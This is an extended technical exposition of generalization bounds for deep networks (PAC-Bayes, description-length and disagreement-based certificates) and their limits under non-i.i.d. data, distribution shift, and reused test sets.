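The limit on the noise usually loosens the bound most. A deep network can amplify a small change at each layer, so only very small noise meets the condition, and a posterior that narrow has a large KL divergence. Yi and colleagues adapt the noise to how sensitive the outputs are to different parameters, which gives bounds comparable to or tighter than earlier ones of this type.

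### The first informative certificates

In 2001, Langford and Caruana applied PAC-Bayes to neural networks with only two hidden units, trained on several hundred examples. They set the width of Q by measuring how far they could move each parameter before the training error rose noticeably. This method fails in large networks, where a single parameter often has almost no effect on the training error.

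In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) chose Q by minimizing the bound. They split MNIST into two classes, digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9, and used 55,000 training images. Their ReLU networks had one to three hidden layers and between 326,000 and 2.4 million parameters. Ordinary training brought the training error to 0.2 percent or less.

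They then made Q a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained parameters, with a separate variance for each parameter. The prior was a Gaussian centred on the random initial parameters, which do not depend on the data. They used gradient descent to adjust the centre and variances of Q to minimize the bound. Widening Q lowers the KL divergence as long as Q is narrower than the prior, but it raises the training error once Q includes worse networks. To let the prior's variance depend on the data as well, they listed possible values in advance and divided δ among them with a union bound. They drew 150,000 networks from Q to estimate its training error and added a small allowance for errors in that estimate.

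The certificates, at 96.5 percent confidence, ranged from 16.1 to 22.3 percent. The randomized predictors made errors on 3.2 to 3.5 percent of the test images, and the original networks on 1.3 to 1.8 percent. In the best case, the randomized predictor had a training error of 2.8 percent and a KL divergence of 5,144 nats, or about 0.094 per example, and inverting kl with these values gives 16.1 percent. The certificates were around five times the randomized predictors' test error, but they were far from vacuous, since guessing on this task gives an error of 50 percent.

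Dziugaite and Roy also trained a network with one layer of 600 hidden units on random labels. The KL divergence was 201,131 nats for this network, compared with 5,144 for a network of the same design trained on true labels. The bound for random labels was vacuous, as it should be for a network whose test error was about 50 percent. Unlike a VC bound, a PAC-Bayes bound can distinguish the two networks, because the KL divergence depends on the learned parameters.

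Dziugaite and Roy favour the explanation that gradient descent finds good solutions when a large volume of nearly equally good ones surrounds them, often called a *flat minimum*. Their certificates prove that such volumes exist around these networks and are large enough to guarantee some generalization. The certificates do not prove that gradient descent generally finds such volumes, and the gap between 3 percent and 16 percent remains unexplained.

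### Priors learned from part of the data

A prior must not depend on the examples used to compute the certificate, but it may depend on others. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, used this freedom to obtain much lower risk bounds. They trained an ordinary network on part of the training set and centred the prior on its weights. They then fitted the posterior with all the training data and computed the certificate from the examples that had not been used for the prior. They also replaced the simple square-root bound in the training objective with a bound that is tighter when the true risk is below 25 percent.

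The table shows their lowest certificate for each setting, in percent, on the full ten-class tasks. A "random" prior is centred on the network's random initial weights.

| Task and network | Prior | Test error at the prior's centre | Test error of the randomized predictor | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | Random | 87.9 | 9.2 | 31.6 |
| MNIST, convolutional | Random | 94.8 | 5.1 | 21.7 |
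| MNIST, fully connected | Learned from 50% of the data | 2.02 | 2.02 | 2.79 |
| MNIST, convolutional | Learned from 50% of the data | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.55 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | Learned from 70% of the data | 14.9 | 14.8 | 16.7 |

With learned priors, the certificates are close to the test errors, even for a CIFAR-10 network with about 13 million parameters. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues present this as a step towards *self-certified learning*, which uses one data set to both train and certify a predictor, with no separate test set.

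However, the predictors' accuracy came almost entirely from the learned priors. For the convolutional network on MNIST, the centre of the prior and the final predictor have the same test error, and the KL divergence is about 0.0001 nats per example. The certificate is therefore close to the one obtained by training on half of the data and testing on the other half.

When the posterior did improve on a learned prior, the certificate was worse. For a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 whose prior had an error of 25.2 percent, one training objective reduced the test error to 23.1 percent but gave a certificate of 37.3 percent. Another gave a test error of 25.4 percent and a certificate of 29.0 percent. The bound includes a penalty that grows as the posterior moves away from the prior, so the predictors with the lowest certificates learn little from the second part of the data.

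### Certificates without learned priors

In *Advances in PAC-Bayesian certification of deep neural networks*, García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernandez and Shawe-Taylor (2026) went back to priors that use no data because they regard a learned prior, on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, as equivalent to splitting the data into training and test sets, with extra complications. They give this reason in the preprint, *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025).

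Training needs a smooth loss, so earlier work minimized a bound on a smooth substitute for the 0–1 loss and computed the certificate for the 0–1 loss afterwards. But the best balance between training error and KL divergence is different for the two losses. García-Pérez and colleagues observed that the losses were roughly proportional during training, so they estimated the ratio between them and used it to correct the balance. They also derived tighter explicit approximations to the inverse of kl.

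On MNIST, their best certificate for a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 600 units was 31.5 percent. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had obtained 31.6 percent for the same design in 2020, so the better optimization improved the best known certificate on this benchmark by only 0.1 percentage points.

On CIFAR-10, they obtained the first non-vacuous certificates on the 0–1 loss with a prior that uses no data. The lowest was 73.8 percent, for a four-layer network with 9,946 parameters. Random guessing among ten classes has an error rate of 90 percent, so the certificate proves that the predictor learned something, but the predictor could still be wrong nearly three times out of four. The certificate is high partly because the randomized predictor itself performs poorly, with a training error of up to 58.7 percent. The certificate for a network with 315,722 parameters was 75.8 percent.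 For larger networks, the optimization left the posterior equal to the prior, so the KL divergence was zero and the certificate was vacuous.

García-Pérez and colleagues blame the KL divergence, which they say grows with the number of parameters even when far fewer numbers could describe what the network has learned. They think it very unlikely that PAC-Bayes in its present form will explain why deep learning works. The MNIST results from 2017 fit this account only partly. The largest of those networks had seven times as many parameters as the smallest, but its KL divergence was only about 50% higher. A network's size may therefore matter less than how far training must move its parameters, and how precisely it must set them, for the network to do the task.

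## Compression bounds, certificates for unmodified networks, and comparison with a held-out test

A compression bound penalizes a network for the length of its description, so even a network with a million parameters gets a small penalty if a short file is enough to reconstruct it.

### The description-length bound

Before seeing the data, fix a code, which is a rule that turns strings of bits into classifiers. The code must be *prefix-free*, meaning that no valid string is the beginning of another. Now toss a fair coin until the results spell out a valid string. A particular string of k bits comes up with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and only one string can come up, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. They can therefore serve as the prior P(f) in the weighted union bound, whose penalty term ln(1/P(f)) is at most k ln 2 for a k-bit description. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier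 f with a description of k bits satisfies

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

This is the *description-length bound*, also called an Occam bound after the principle of preferring simple explanations. The penalty depends almost entirely on k/n, the number of bits per training example.

For a margin of 10 percentage points from 60,000 examples, the numerator can be at most 2 × 60,000 × 0.1², or 1,200 nats. At 95 percent confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3 nats. The remaining 1,197 nats equal about 1,700 bits, enough for about 54 parameters of 32 bits each. If the network makes no training errors, the tighter kl form of the PAC-Bayes theorem allows about 9,100 bits for the same margin.

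The bits only have to record what training added, so they don't need to encode anything fixed before seeing the data, including the network's architecture, its random initial parameters and the decompression program.

### Compressing image classifiers

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, applied this idea using compression methods that engineers had developed to fit networks onto phones. They took LeNet-5, an early image classifier with 431,000 parameters, trained on MNIST, deleted all but 1.5 percent of its weights, and rounded the rest to a short list of shared values. This reduced the network to 8.1 kilobytes. Because the network also tolerated a little random noise in its weights, they did not need to specify the weights exactly, which reduced the effective size to 6.23 kilobytes, or about 51,000 bits.

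The certificate was 46 percent. Nearly all of it comes from the length of the description, since 51,000 bits for 60,000 examples would give a certificate of about 45 percent even with no training errors.

On ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues compressed a small network called MobileNet to an effective size of 350 kilobytes and certified an error rate of at most 96.5 percent. This was the first non-vacuous certificate for ImageNet, but it was only slightly better than the 99.9 percent error rate of random guessing among 1,000 categories. They estimated that the bound would become sharp if a network with 10 percent training error and 30 percent test error could be compressed to 30 kilobytes. The kl formula would give that network a certificate of about 32 percent.

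Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, made the descriptions much shorter by changing how they trained the network. They set its D parameters to θ₀ + Pw, where θ₀ is the random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix and w is a list of d numbers, with d much smaller than D. They trained only w, whereas ordinary training adjusts all D parameters freely. They rounded the entries of w to a few values, which they also learned during training, and gave the most common values the shortest codes. A smaller d shortens the description but makes the training data harder to fit, so they searched for the d with the lowest bound and added a few bits to the description to record the choice.

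For LeNet-5 on MNIST, this reduced the description to 0.38 kilobytes and the certificate to 11.6 percent. On CIFAR-10, the certificate was 58.2 percent with a prior that used no data. This is lower than the 73.8 percent that García-Pérez and colleagues reported in 2026, so their result can have been the first of its kind only among bounds that do not compress the network. On ImageNet, the certificate was still 93.5 percent.

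Lotfi and colleagues lowered the CIFAR-10 certificate to 16.6 percent by using a data-dependent prior. They trained a first network in the ordinary way on part of the data, then described the final network by its differences from the first. As with the learned priors of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, nearly all the learning happened in the first stage, and the best descriptions contained almost no information. When Lotfi and colleagues instead applied Hoeffding's inequality to the first network's error on the held-out examples, the certificates matched or beat earlier ones that used data-dependent priors.

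### Why a network that fits random labels has no short description

The 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 can be labeled with ten categories in 10^50,000 ways, or about 2^166,096. A prefix-free code has at most 2ᵏ descriptions of k bits or fewer, and each describes a network that labels the images in only one way. If the labels are random, the probability that any of these networks reproduces them all is therefore at most 2ᵏ divided by 2^166,096. For k = 166,000, this is less than one in 10²⁸. A network that fits the random labels perfectly therefore almost certainly needs a description of at least 166,000 bits, or about 21 kilobytes, however it is compressed.

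This limit agrees with the bound. A description of 166,096 bits is ln 10 nats per example, and for a network with no training errors the kl formula then gives a certified error of at most 90 percent, which is the error rate of guessing. Lotfi and colleagues needed only about 3,100 bits to describe a network that classifies most MNIST images correctly, while 60,000 random labels would take 199,000 bits.

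Zhou and colleagues prove a more general result. If a training method tends to make fewer errors on its training data than on new data, its output contains information about which examples it was trained on, which takes bits to store. They also tested this on 56-layer networks that had fitted CIFAR-10 with different proportions of random labels. Deleting half the weights barely changed the training accuracy of any network, presumably because the remaining weights could still store the labels. When they deleted more, accuracy fell faster for the networks with more random labels.

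Lotfi and colleagues' certificates for random labels were 100 percent for every value of d. When d was small, the network could not fit the labels, and when d was large, its description was too long.

### Certificates for networks left as trained

A compression bound covers the compressed network. The original may behave differently, and it is usually the one people want to use. One way to cover it is to compare it with a simpler classifier. If the original network f mislabels an image, then either the simpler classifier h mislabels it too or the two give different answers. Hence

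R(f) ≤ R(h) + P[ f and h disagree ]

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, use this inequality with a surrogate h that has a good certificate of its own. Estimating the disagreement requires new images but no labels, and unlabelled images are usually much cheaper than labelled ones.

A ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, had a test error of 5.84 percent after training on CIFAR-10. Its certificate, obtained through a compressed surrogate, was 35.1 percent. The surrogate's own certificate was 20.2 percent, and the disagreement between the two networks added about 15 points. Much of this addition was unavoidable, because the surrogate had a test error of 14.95 percent and the two networks must therefore disagree on at least 9 percent of images. The sum of the surrogate's error and the disagreement cannot be lower than about 24 percent.

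They also tried *sample compression*, which describes a classifier by listing the few training examples that determine it. The remaining examples serve as a test set, with a penalty for having chosen the list after seeing the data. A random list needs no penalty. Random lists gave the best certificate, 17.4 percent, compared with 57.1 percent or more for lists chosen by an algorithm. Bazinet and colleagues point out that with a random list the surrogate's certificate is just a test-set bound.

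Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, use the network's own last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which it computes its final answer. To classify an image, their surrogate finds the training images with the most similar numbers and takes a majority vote of their labels. They divide the training set into five parts and train a second network on four of them. The certificate adds three error rates, each with an allowance for sampling:

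- how often the nearest-neighbour vote is wrong on the fifth part
- how often the vote and the second network disagree on the fifth part
- how often the second network and the original disagree on new, unlabelled images

For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with a test error of 4.3 percent, the three observed rates were 5.7, 1.8 and 1.2 percent, and the certificate was 12.4 percent. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the certificate was 44.6 percent. Göring and colleagues describe their CIFAR-100 certificates as the first non-vacuous ones they know of. This claim can only hold for unmodified networks, because Lotfi and colleagues had already obtained CIFAR-100 certificates of 94.6 percent without a data-dependent prior and 44.4 percent with one.

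The nearest-neighbour vote is unnecessary if the aim is the lowest certificate. The fifth part has labels and was not used to train the second network, so one could measure that network's error rate there directly. That error rate can't exceed the sum of the first two rates, because the second network is wrong only when the vote is wrong or the two disagree.

### A bound that would certify memorization

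Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, use no surrogate. They divide the input space into regions, 200 in their main experiments, and calculate a penalty from the number of training images in each. They applied the bound to 30 ImageNet networks with up to 645 million parameters. The certificates ranged from 40.1 to 55.9 percent when they placed the regions randomly, and from 30.0 to 45.7 percent when they used the validation images to place them.

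With the randomly placed regions, the penalty is 36.65 percentage points for every network, so the bound ranks the networks by training error alone. The network with the lowest certificate had a test error of 20.3 percent, while the network with the lowest test error, 11.8 percent, had a higher certificate.

The theorem cannot be correct as stated, because a memorizing classifier violates its bound. Such a classifier, like the earlier one for cat photographs, makes no errors on the 1.28 million training images, so the formula certifies an error of at most 36.65 percent, but the classifier's true error is about 99.9 percent. The theorem explicitly allows the model to depend on the training sample, and this classifier violates the bound on every sample, not just a few unlucky ones.

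The mistake appears to be early in the proof, where Than and Phan replace the trained model with a fixed one and then treat the training examples in each region as independent draws, given that model. But knowing the trained model gives information about the examples, and for the memorizing classifier it reveals all of them.

Bazinet and colleagues objected instead that the bound is vacuous. They calculated it for their own networks, using the data reserved for measuring disagreement, and got error bounds of 86.6 percent on MNIST and 90.6 percent on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 90 percent. This does not contradict the ImageNet figures, because the penalty shrinks as the number of examples grows, and Than and Phan report that the bound needs roughly 10,000 examples to become non-vacuous. But if the theorem behind the bound fails, it matters little whether the bound is below the error rate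 of guessing.

### The ImageNet-V2 certificate

Göring and colleagues also present certificates under distribution shift, which would be important if they held for images unlike the ones sampled. They built nearest-neighbour classifiers from the last hidden layer of networks that others had already trained, using 80 percent of a labelled data set as the neighbours and testing on the other 20 percent. When the network is fixed in advance, the second and third error rates disappear, and the certificate is a held-out test of the nearest-neighbour classifier.

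With DINOv2-L, a large pretrained image network, the classifier had an error of 20.9 percent on ImageNet's validation images and a certificate of 23.1 percent. On ImageNet-V2, which contains newer photographs collected to resemble the original test set, the error was 37.5 percent and the certificate was 43.0 percent. Göring and colleagues conclude that the certificate extends to distribution shift, and they attribute the wider gap between certificate and error, 5.5 points instead of 2.2, to the harder setting.

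However, both the neighbours and the test images for the second certificate came from ImageNet-V2. The certificate therefore covers the distribution its labelled sample came from, like any other held-out test. A certificate under distribution shift would have to bound the error on ImageNet-V2 using labelled images from ImageNet, which this method does not do.

The gap is wider mostly because the test sample is smaller. Of ImageNet-V2's 10,000 images, 2,000 are used for testing, compared with 10,000 from ImageNet's validation set. At an error rate of 37.5 percent, the formula gives a gap of 5.5 points with 2,000 test images and 2.6 points with 10,000. The higher error rate accounts only for the difference between 2.2 and 2.6 points. The rise in error from 20.9 to 37.5 percent doesn't measure the shift alone either, since the ImageNet-V2 classifier had 8,000 labelled images to search for neighbours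 instead of 40,000.

### What these bounds add to a held-out test

The table compares certificates for CIFAR-10. The last row gives the exact binomial limit at 95 percent confidence for the 10,000 test images, calculated from the test error that Göring and colleagues report.

| Method | Predictor covered | Data needed besides the training set | Certificate (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues, data-free prior | Compressed network | None | 58.2 |
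| Lotfi and colleagues, data-dependent prior | Compressed network | None | 16.6 |
| Bazinet and colleagues, random list | ResNet-18 as trained | Unlabelled images | 17.4 |
| Göring and colleagues | ResNet-50 as trained | Unlabelled images | 12.4 |
| Held-out test | The same ResNet-50 | 10,000 labelled images | Under 4.7 |

The held-out test is the simplest method and gives by far the lowest certified error. The difference is similar for the ResNet-18. Bazinet and colleagues set aside about 9,000 images to measure disagreement, without using the labels. With the labels, a test on the same images would have certified an error of about 6.4 percent at their confidence level of 99 percent.

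A held-out test can give better certificates than PAC-Bayes even when labelled examples are scarce, which is when methods that hold none back should have an advantage. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) compared the two on data sets of 30 to 60 examples. The tasks were simple and artificial, with a single number as each input, so the researchers could optimize the prior, the learning method and even the form of the bound to make the certificates as low as possible. The PAC-Bayes certificates were about as good as those from a commonly used approximation to the held-out test bound, but the exact binomial version of that bound was better than both.

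Part of the reason is mathematical. If the posterior equals the prior, the learner has learned nothing from the sample, and a PAC-Bayes bound is in effect a test bound. Foong and colleagues show that no bound from the standard family of PAC-Bayes proofs can match the exact binomial limit in this case. They conclude that PAC-Bayes would need a new proof technique to compete with the best test bounds on small data sets.

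Disagreement bounds are more useful when someone replaces one network with another. Developers often round a network's parameters to fewer bits to make it faster, and they want to know how much accuracy they lose. Bazinet and colleagues rounded the parameters of two language models that classify product reviews as positive or negative. Using only unlabelled reviews, they certified that rounding to 4 bits changed the true error by at most about 2 percentage points. This bound on the change doesn't require a good certificate for either model's error.

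Bounds that hold for every classifier at once also avoid the problem of reusing a test set. But developers can usually do so by saving some labelled examples for a final test, which is a much smaller sacrifice than accepting a certified error bound several times higher.

### Whether a bound can explain generalization

Supporters of compression bounds argue that the bounds, unlike a held-out test, give a reason why a network does well on new data. Zhou and colleagues say the purpose of such bounds is to provide evidence that a particular property matters for generalization, rather than to estimate the error accurately, which a test can do. On this view, even a certified error bound of 96.5 percent is informative, because it shows that compressibility alone guarantees some success on new images.

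The best evidence for this comes from experiments that change the data or the network. Lotfi and colleagues compared convolutional networks, which detect the same local patterns anywhere in an image, with fully connected ones, which have no such structure. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the convolutional network compressed better and had a smaller bound on its error, consistent with its better performance in practice. When they shuffled the pixels, it lost its advantage in both compression and accuracy. Starting from a network trained on ImageNet reduced the certified error bound on CIFAR-10 from 58.2 to 35.1 percent, consistent with the common experience that pretraining helps.

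They also used the bounds to test the popular explanation that networks reach good solutions because of the randomness in stochastic gradient descent. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the best certificate was 74.7 percent with stochastic gradient descent and 75.3 percent when every step used the whole training set. The randomness therefore seems to make little difference to how well these networks compress.

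There are good reasons to doubt that compression fully explains generalization. The bounds are tighter for networks with fewer parameters, but larger networks tend to generalize better in practice. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that better compression methods might reverse the ranking. They also don't claim that a network must be compressible to generalize. Their certificates cover networks trained in a small random subspace, so they don't show whether ordinary networks generalize for the same reason.

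Göring and colleagues propose a different explanation, that networks generalize when the last hidden layer places images of the same category close together. They trained six-layer networks on photographs of house numbers and added a penalty that pushed images of the same category apart. Training accuracy stayed near 100 percent, but test accuracy fell towards the 10 percent expected from guessing. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they changed the arrangement deliberately and generalization failed. But they measure the arrangement by how well nearest neighbours predict the labels of new images, which is already a form of generalization. They also do not explain why ordinary training produces such an arrangement.

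Compression gives a reason for generalization that does not rely on performance on new images, and it distinguishes real labels from random ones. It does not yet explain why larger networks succeed, or most of the gap between a certified error of 58 percent and the much lower error of a good CIFAR-10 classifier. Data-dependent priors close most of that gap numerically, but the bound does not explain the learning that went into the prior.

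## Where the proofs use independent and identically distributed data

All the bounds so far assume i.i.d. data, meaning that the photographs in the sample are independent of each other and all come from the same distribution D. The proofs use independence for one type of calculation, and a weaker condition is often enough for it. The requirement that all the photographs come from D determines which photographs the certificate applies to, and nothing in the proofs can replace it.

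### Independence in the three proofs

The proof of Hoeffding's inequality needs independence for one step, which *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* marks "by independence". This step writes the average of exp(λS), where S is the total shortfall of the observed losses, as a product of n factors, one for each photograph. Each factor is at most exp(λ²/8).

Suppose the 10,000 test photographs are 100 videos with 100 identical frames each. The classifier gets all the frames of a video right or all of them wrong, so the 100 factors for one video are equal. The average of their product is then at most exp(100²λ²/8), instead of exp(100λ²/8). With this change, the rest of the proof gives a margin of 12 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, the same as for 100 independent photographs. The ordinary formula with n = 10,000 would give only 1.2 points.

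In the PAC-Bayes proof, the change-of-measure inequality holds for any data. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2020) shows that the proof needs the i.i.d. assumption only afterwards, to bound the average of exp(n·kl), where kl is the small kl between a network's observed and true error. For i.i.d. examples, *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* bounds this average by 2√n. If all n photographs are copies of one photograph, a classifier makes either 0 or n errors, and the average is 2ⁿ when its true error is 50 percent. With 2ⁿ in place of 2√n, the certified upper bound on true error is at least 50 percent, even for a predictor with no training errors and no KL penalty.

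The VC proof compares the training sample with a ghost sample by pooling the two and dividing them again at random. This works because exchanging a training photograph for a ghost photograph produces an equally likely pair of samples. With video, the exchange could put a frame from one film in the middle of another, so the new pair may be less likely than the original. Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026) describe the same problem for text in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*. The ghost-sample argument assumes that replacing a training point with an independent one doesn't affect the rest of the sequence, but each word in a text depends on the words before it.

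### Substitutes for independence

The exchange step requires only *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the examples is equally likely. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose one of two archives and then draws every photograph from that archive. The photographs are exchangeable but not independent, since the first one may reveal which archive the others come from. The error on some of them still predicts the error on the rest, but it does not bound the average error over both archives, because the sample comes from only one. Exchangeable examples must all have the same distribution, since otherwise their order would matter.

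Another substitute is *mixing*, which means that examples become less dependent on each other as the distance between them grows. Kavian and colleagues model text as N independent sequences of T tokens (words or pieces of words), where each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. Their bound on the expected gap between training and test loss is proportional to √(τI/(2NT)), where I measures how much information the trained model contains about its training data, and τ increases with the time it takes for the starting point of the process to stop mattering. For independent tokens τ is 4, so a process with τ = 400 needs 100 times as much text for the same bound. The bound also grows with the number of earlier tokens the model uses, because changing one token affects every prediction that depends on it. The test loss is an average over new sequences from the process that generated the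 training text.

A third method takes the examples in order and compares each loss with its expected value given the earlier examples. The running total of the differences is a *martingale*, a sequence whose expected next value, given the past, equals its current value. In the proof of Hoeffding's inequality, one can then average over the last photograph while holding the earlier ones fixed, apply Hoeffding's lemma, and repeat this for each earlier photograph in turn. The margin for a fixed classifier is the same as for independent data. Some bounds for language models apply this method to individual tokens.

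However, the martingale method bounds a different quantity, the average of the n conditional expected losses. If the sample is one photograph repeated 10,000 times, the expected loss on every copy after the first is the loss already observed. The bound is correct but gives almost no information about other photographs.

### What identical distribution contributes

Suppose testers independently draw 5,000 photographs from a daytime archive and 5,000 from a nighttime one. The photographs have different distributions, but the average of exp(λS) still splits into factors, and Hoeffding's lemma applies to each factor whatever its distribution. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* notes that most inequalities of this kind remain valid if R(f) stands for the average of the true risks under the distributions sampled. A certificate of 4.2 percent then bounds the average of the daytime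 and nighttime error rates, so the nighttime rate could be as high as 8.4 percent if the classifier made no errors by day.

So the inequality itself does not need identical distributions. That condition lets R(f) stand for the error on a single distribution D, and the certificate applies to future photographs only if they come from D too. Rivasplata and colleagues define the true risk as an average over "the distribution that generates one random example". No step in the Hoeffding, VC or PAC-Bayes proofs refers to any other data distribution.

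Assuming exchangeability, mixing or a martingale structure instead of independence allows the sampled examples to depend on each other, but the resulting bounds still apply only to the process that produced the sample. Bounds that cover a second distribution need an extra term for how it differs from the first.

### Two worlds with the same certificate

No cleverer proof could avoid this limit. Suppose D contains only daytime photographs, and imagine two worlds in which these photographs have the same labels. Nighttime photographs have their usual labels in the first world and the opposite labels in the second.

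Since D is the same in both worlds, each possible sample has the same probability in both. A given sample also leads to the same trained network, with the same training error, KL divergence and description length, and therefore the same certificate. But the network's nighttime error rates in the two worlds add up to 100 percent, so if it mislabels 10 percent of nighttime photographs in the first, it mislabels 90 percent in the second. An upper limit on nighttime error computed from the sample must therefore be at least 50 percent to be correct in both worlds. A larger sample would not help, because it would still contain only daytime photographs.

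The second world is implausible because a cat is still a cat after dark. This gives us good reason to expect the usual labels at night, but it comes from knowledge about cats, not from the sample. A proof can use such knowledge only as an explicit assumption, and the certificate is then only as reliable as that assumption. Knowing the right labels also doesn't tell us how the network will classify night photographs. Two networks that agree on every daytime photograph have the same true risk under D, even if they disagree on every night photograph.

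### Language models with similar losses and different behaviour

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Position* with small language models, which predict the next symbol in a text. They trained Transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. The training set contained every such string of up to 256 symbols. These strings obey two rules: they have as many a's as b's, and no a comes after a b.

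They then had the models complete every possible eight-symbol prompt, most of which already break the second rule. For example, no string in the language begins with abbbbbba, but a model can still equalize the number of a's and b's by adding four a's. The training loss doesn't depend on how a model completes such prompts, because they have zero probability under the training distribution.

The models still made the counts match on 43.7 percent of the prompts outside the language. Reizinger and colleagues also trained models with an extra loss on these prompts, using either completions that broke the counting rule or completions that followed it.

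| Training | Validation loss | Prompts outside the language with matching counts (percent) | Range across runs (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7 | 33.9–62.9 |
| Extra training against the rule | 0.0223 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra training for the rule | 0.0199 | 83 | 63.4–100 |

The losses differ slightly, but by far too little to predict such different behaviour. The two extreme results come from models trained on prompts outside the language, so they show that such models exist, but not that ordinary training would produce them. Even with ordinary training, the result ranged from about a third to nearly two thirds of the prompts, depending on the random seed.

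Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7 percent to *inductive biases*, tendencies of the architecture and training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues tested this in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024), using five types of network on six artificial languages. Transformers did best on the four more complex languages and poorly on the two simplest. In one of the simple languages, every string starts with b and contains an even number of a's. On prompts that started with a, an older design called an LSTM kept the number of a's even 86 percent of the time. Transformers did so 45 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from chance, although their test loss was almost the same (0.277 against 0.276). This comparison is weaker evidence than the first, because the LSTM also followed the even-number rule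 much more often on prompts inside the language.

Mészáros and colleagues suggest that networks extend the simplest rules that fit their training data. In their experiment, a Transformer trained on the language of matching a's and b's first learned a larger set of strings that obeyed the easier rule, then narrowed this set. If they are right, behaviour outside the training distribution is not arbitrary and might be predictable. Compression bounds also depend on simplicity, since shorter descriptions give tighter bounds, but they limit errors only under D.

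### Inputs with a tiny positive probability

Arguably, every string has some positive probability of appearing in real text, so no string lies outside the support. Reizinger and colleagues extend their argument to this case. They compare the distribution p of training text with a model q by the KL divergence KL(p‖q), which is the model's expected loss minus the lowest possible expected loss. (The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text.) They call a property of p *ε-non-identifiable* if some q without that property has KL(p‖q) ≤ ε.

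Their example is in-context learning, the ability to work out a task from examples in the prompt. They start from an earlier mathematical model of text, in which the most likely answer under p is correct once the prompt contains enough examples. They then construct a q that equals p except on strings made up of n worked examples, a question and an answer. On these strings, they move just enough probability from the most likely answer to the second most likely one to swap the two answers' ranking, so q favours a wrong answer to every such question.

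The divergence is still tiny. On the altered strings, p is at most about twice q, and everywhere else the two are equal, so KL(p‖q) is at most about ln 2 times the total probability of the altered strings. This probability is at most cⁿ, where c is a constant below 1. If c is one half and the prompt has 20 examples, the divergence is less than a millionth of a nat.

The same applies to the two worlds. If one in a million photographs under D was taken at night, a sample of 10,000 has a 99 percent chance of containing none. Every number computed from such a sample is the same in both worlds.

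The construction proves that a model can have a nearly perfect loss without being able to learn in context, but it doesn't show that training would produce such a model. Large language models do learn from examples in their prompts, but Reizinger and colleagues argue that a low test loss doesn't explain why.

### New test sets for ImageNet

Even an attempt to sample the same distribution again can fail. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (the latter is the previous section's ImageNet-V2), following the original procedures as closely as they could. On the new sets, the accuracy of networks from the 2010s fell by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points for ImageNet. The error of the best ImageNet network rose from 17.1 to 27.8 percent. With the 50,000 images in the original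 validation set, the held-out test bound would have allowed for a true error only about half a point above the observed 17.1 percent.

Recht and colleagues considered three possible causes of the drop in accuracy: chance in drawing the new images, a difference between the old and new distributions, and years of tuning networks on the old test images. Chance could explain only about one percentage point. To test the effect of the distribution, they made three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. The versions differed only in how they used each image's *selection frequency*, the share of human annotators who had picked it as an example of its category. Compared with the original set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on one version, 3.2 points lower on another and 2.1 points higher on the third.

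The version with the largest drop was meant to match ImageNet's selection frequencies. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that it did not. Recht and colleagues had estimated each image's frequency from only about ten annotators, which made the estimates noisy. Most images in the new pool had lower true frequencies than ImageNet's, so a high estimate for an image from this pool was more likely to be too high. With 40 annotators per image, the average frequency was 85.2 percent for ImageNet and 80.7 percent for the new set. After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

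This helps explain the drop, but it doesn't lower the networks' error on the new images. The researchers tried hard to copy a well-documented procedure and still produced a different distribution without noticing how it differed. Someone who relies on a certificate usually has much less control over the photographs a network will be given in use.

### Reused test sets

The remaining possible cause is tuning on the old test images. Such tuning would invalidate the held-out test bound even if the test examples were i.i.d., because the proof only covers a classifier chosen without using those examples.

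A developer who never sees the test labels can still exploit the test scores. Suppose half of 10,000 test photographs show a cat, and the developer submits 1,000 classifiers that label each photograph by coin toss. The developer reverses every classifier that scores below 50 percent and combines all 1,000 by majority vote. The classifiers are then right on about 50.4 percent of the test photographs on average, and the vote is right on about 60 percent. The held-out test bound would certify an error of at most about 41 percent, but the vote's true error is 50 percent.

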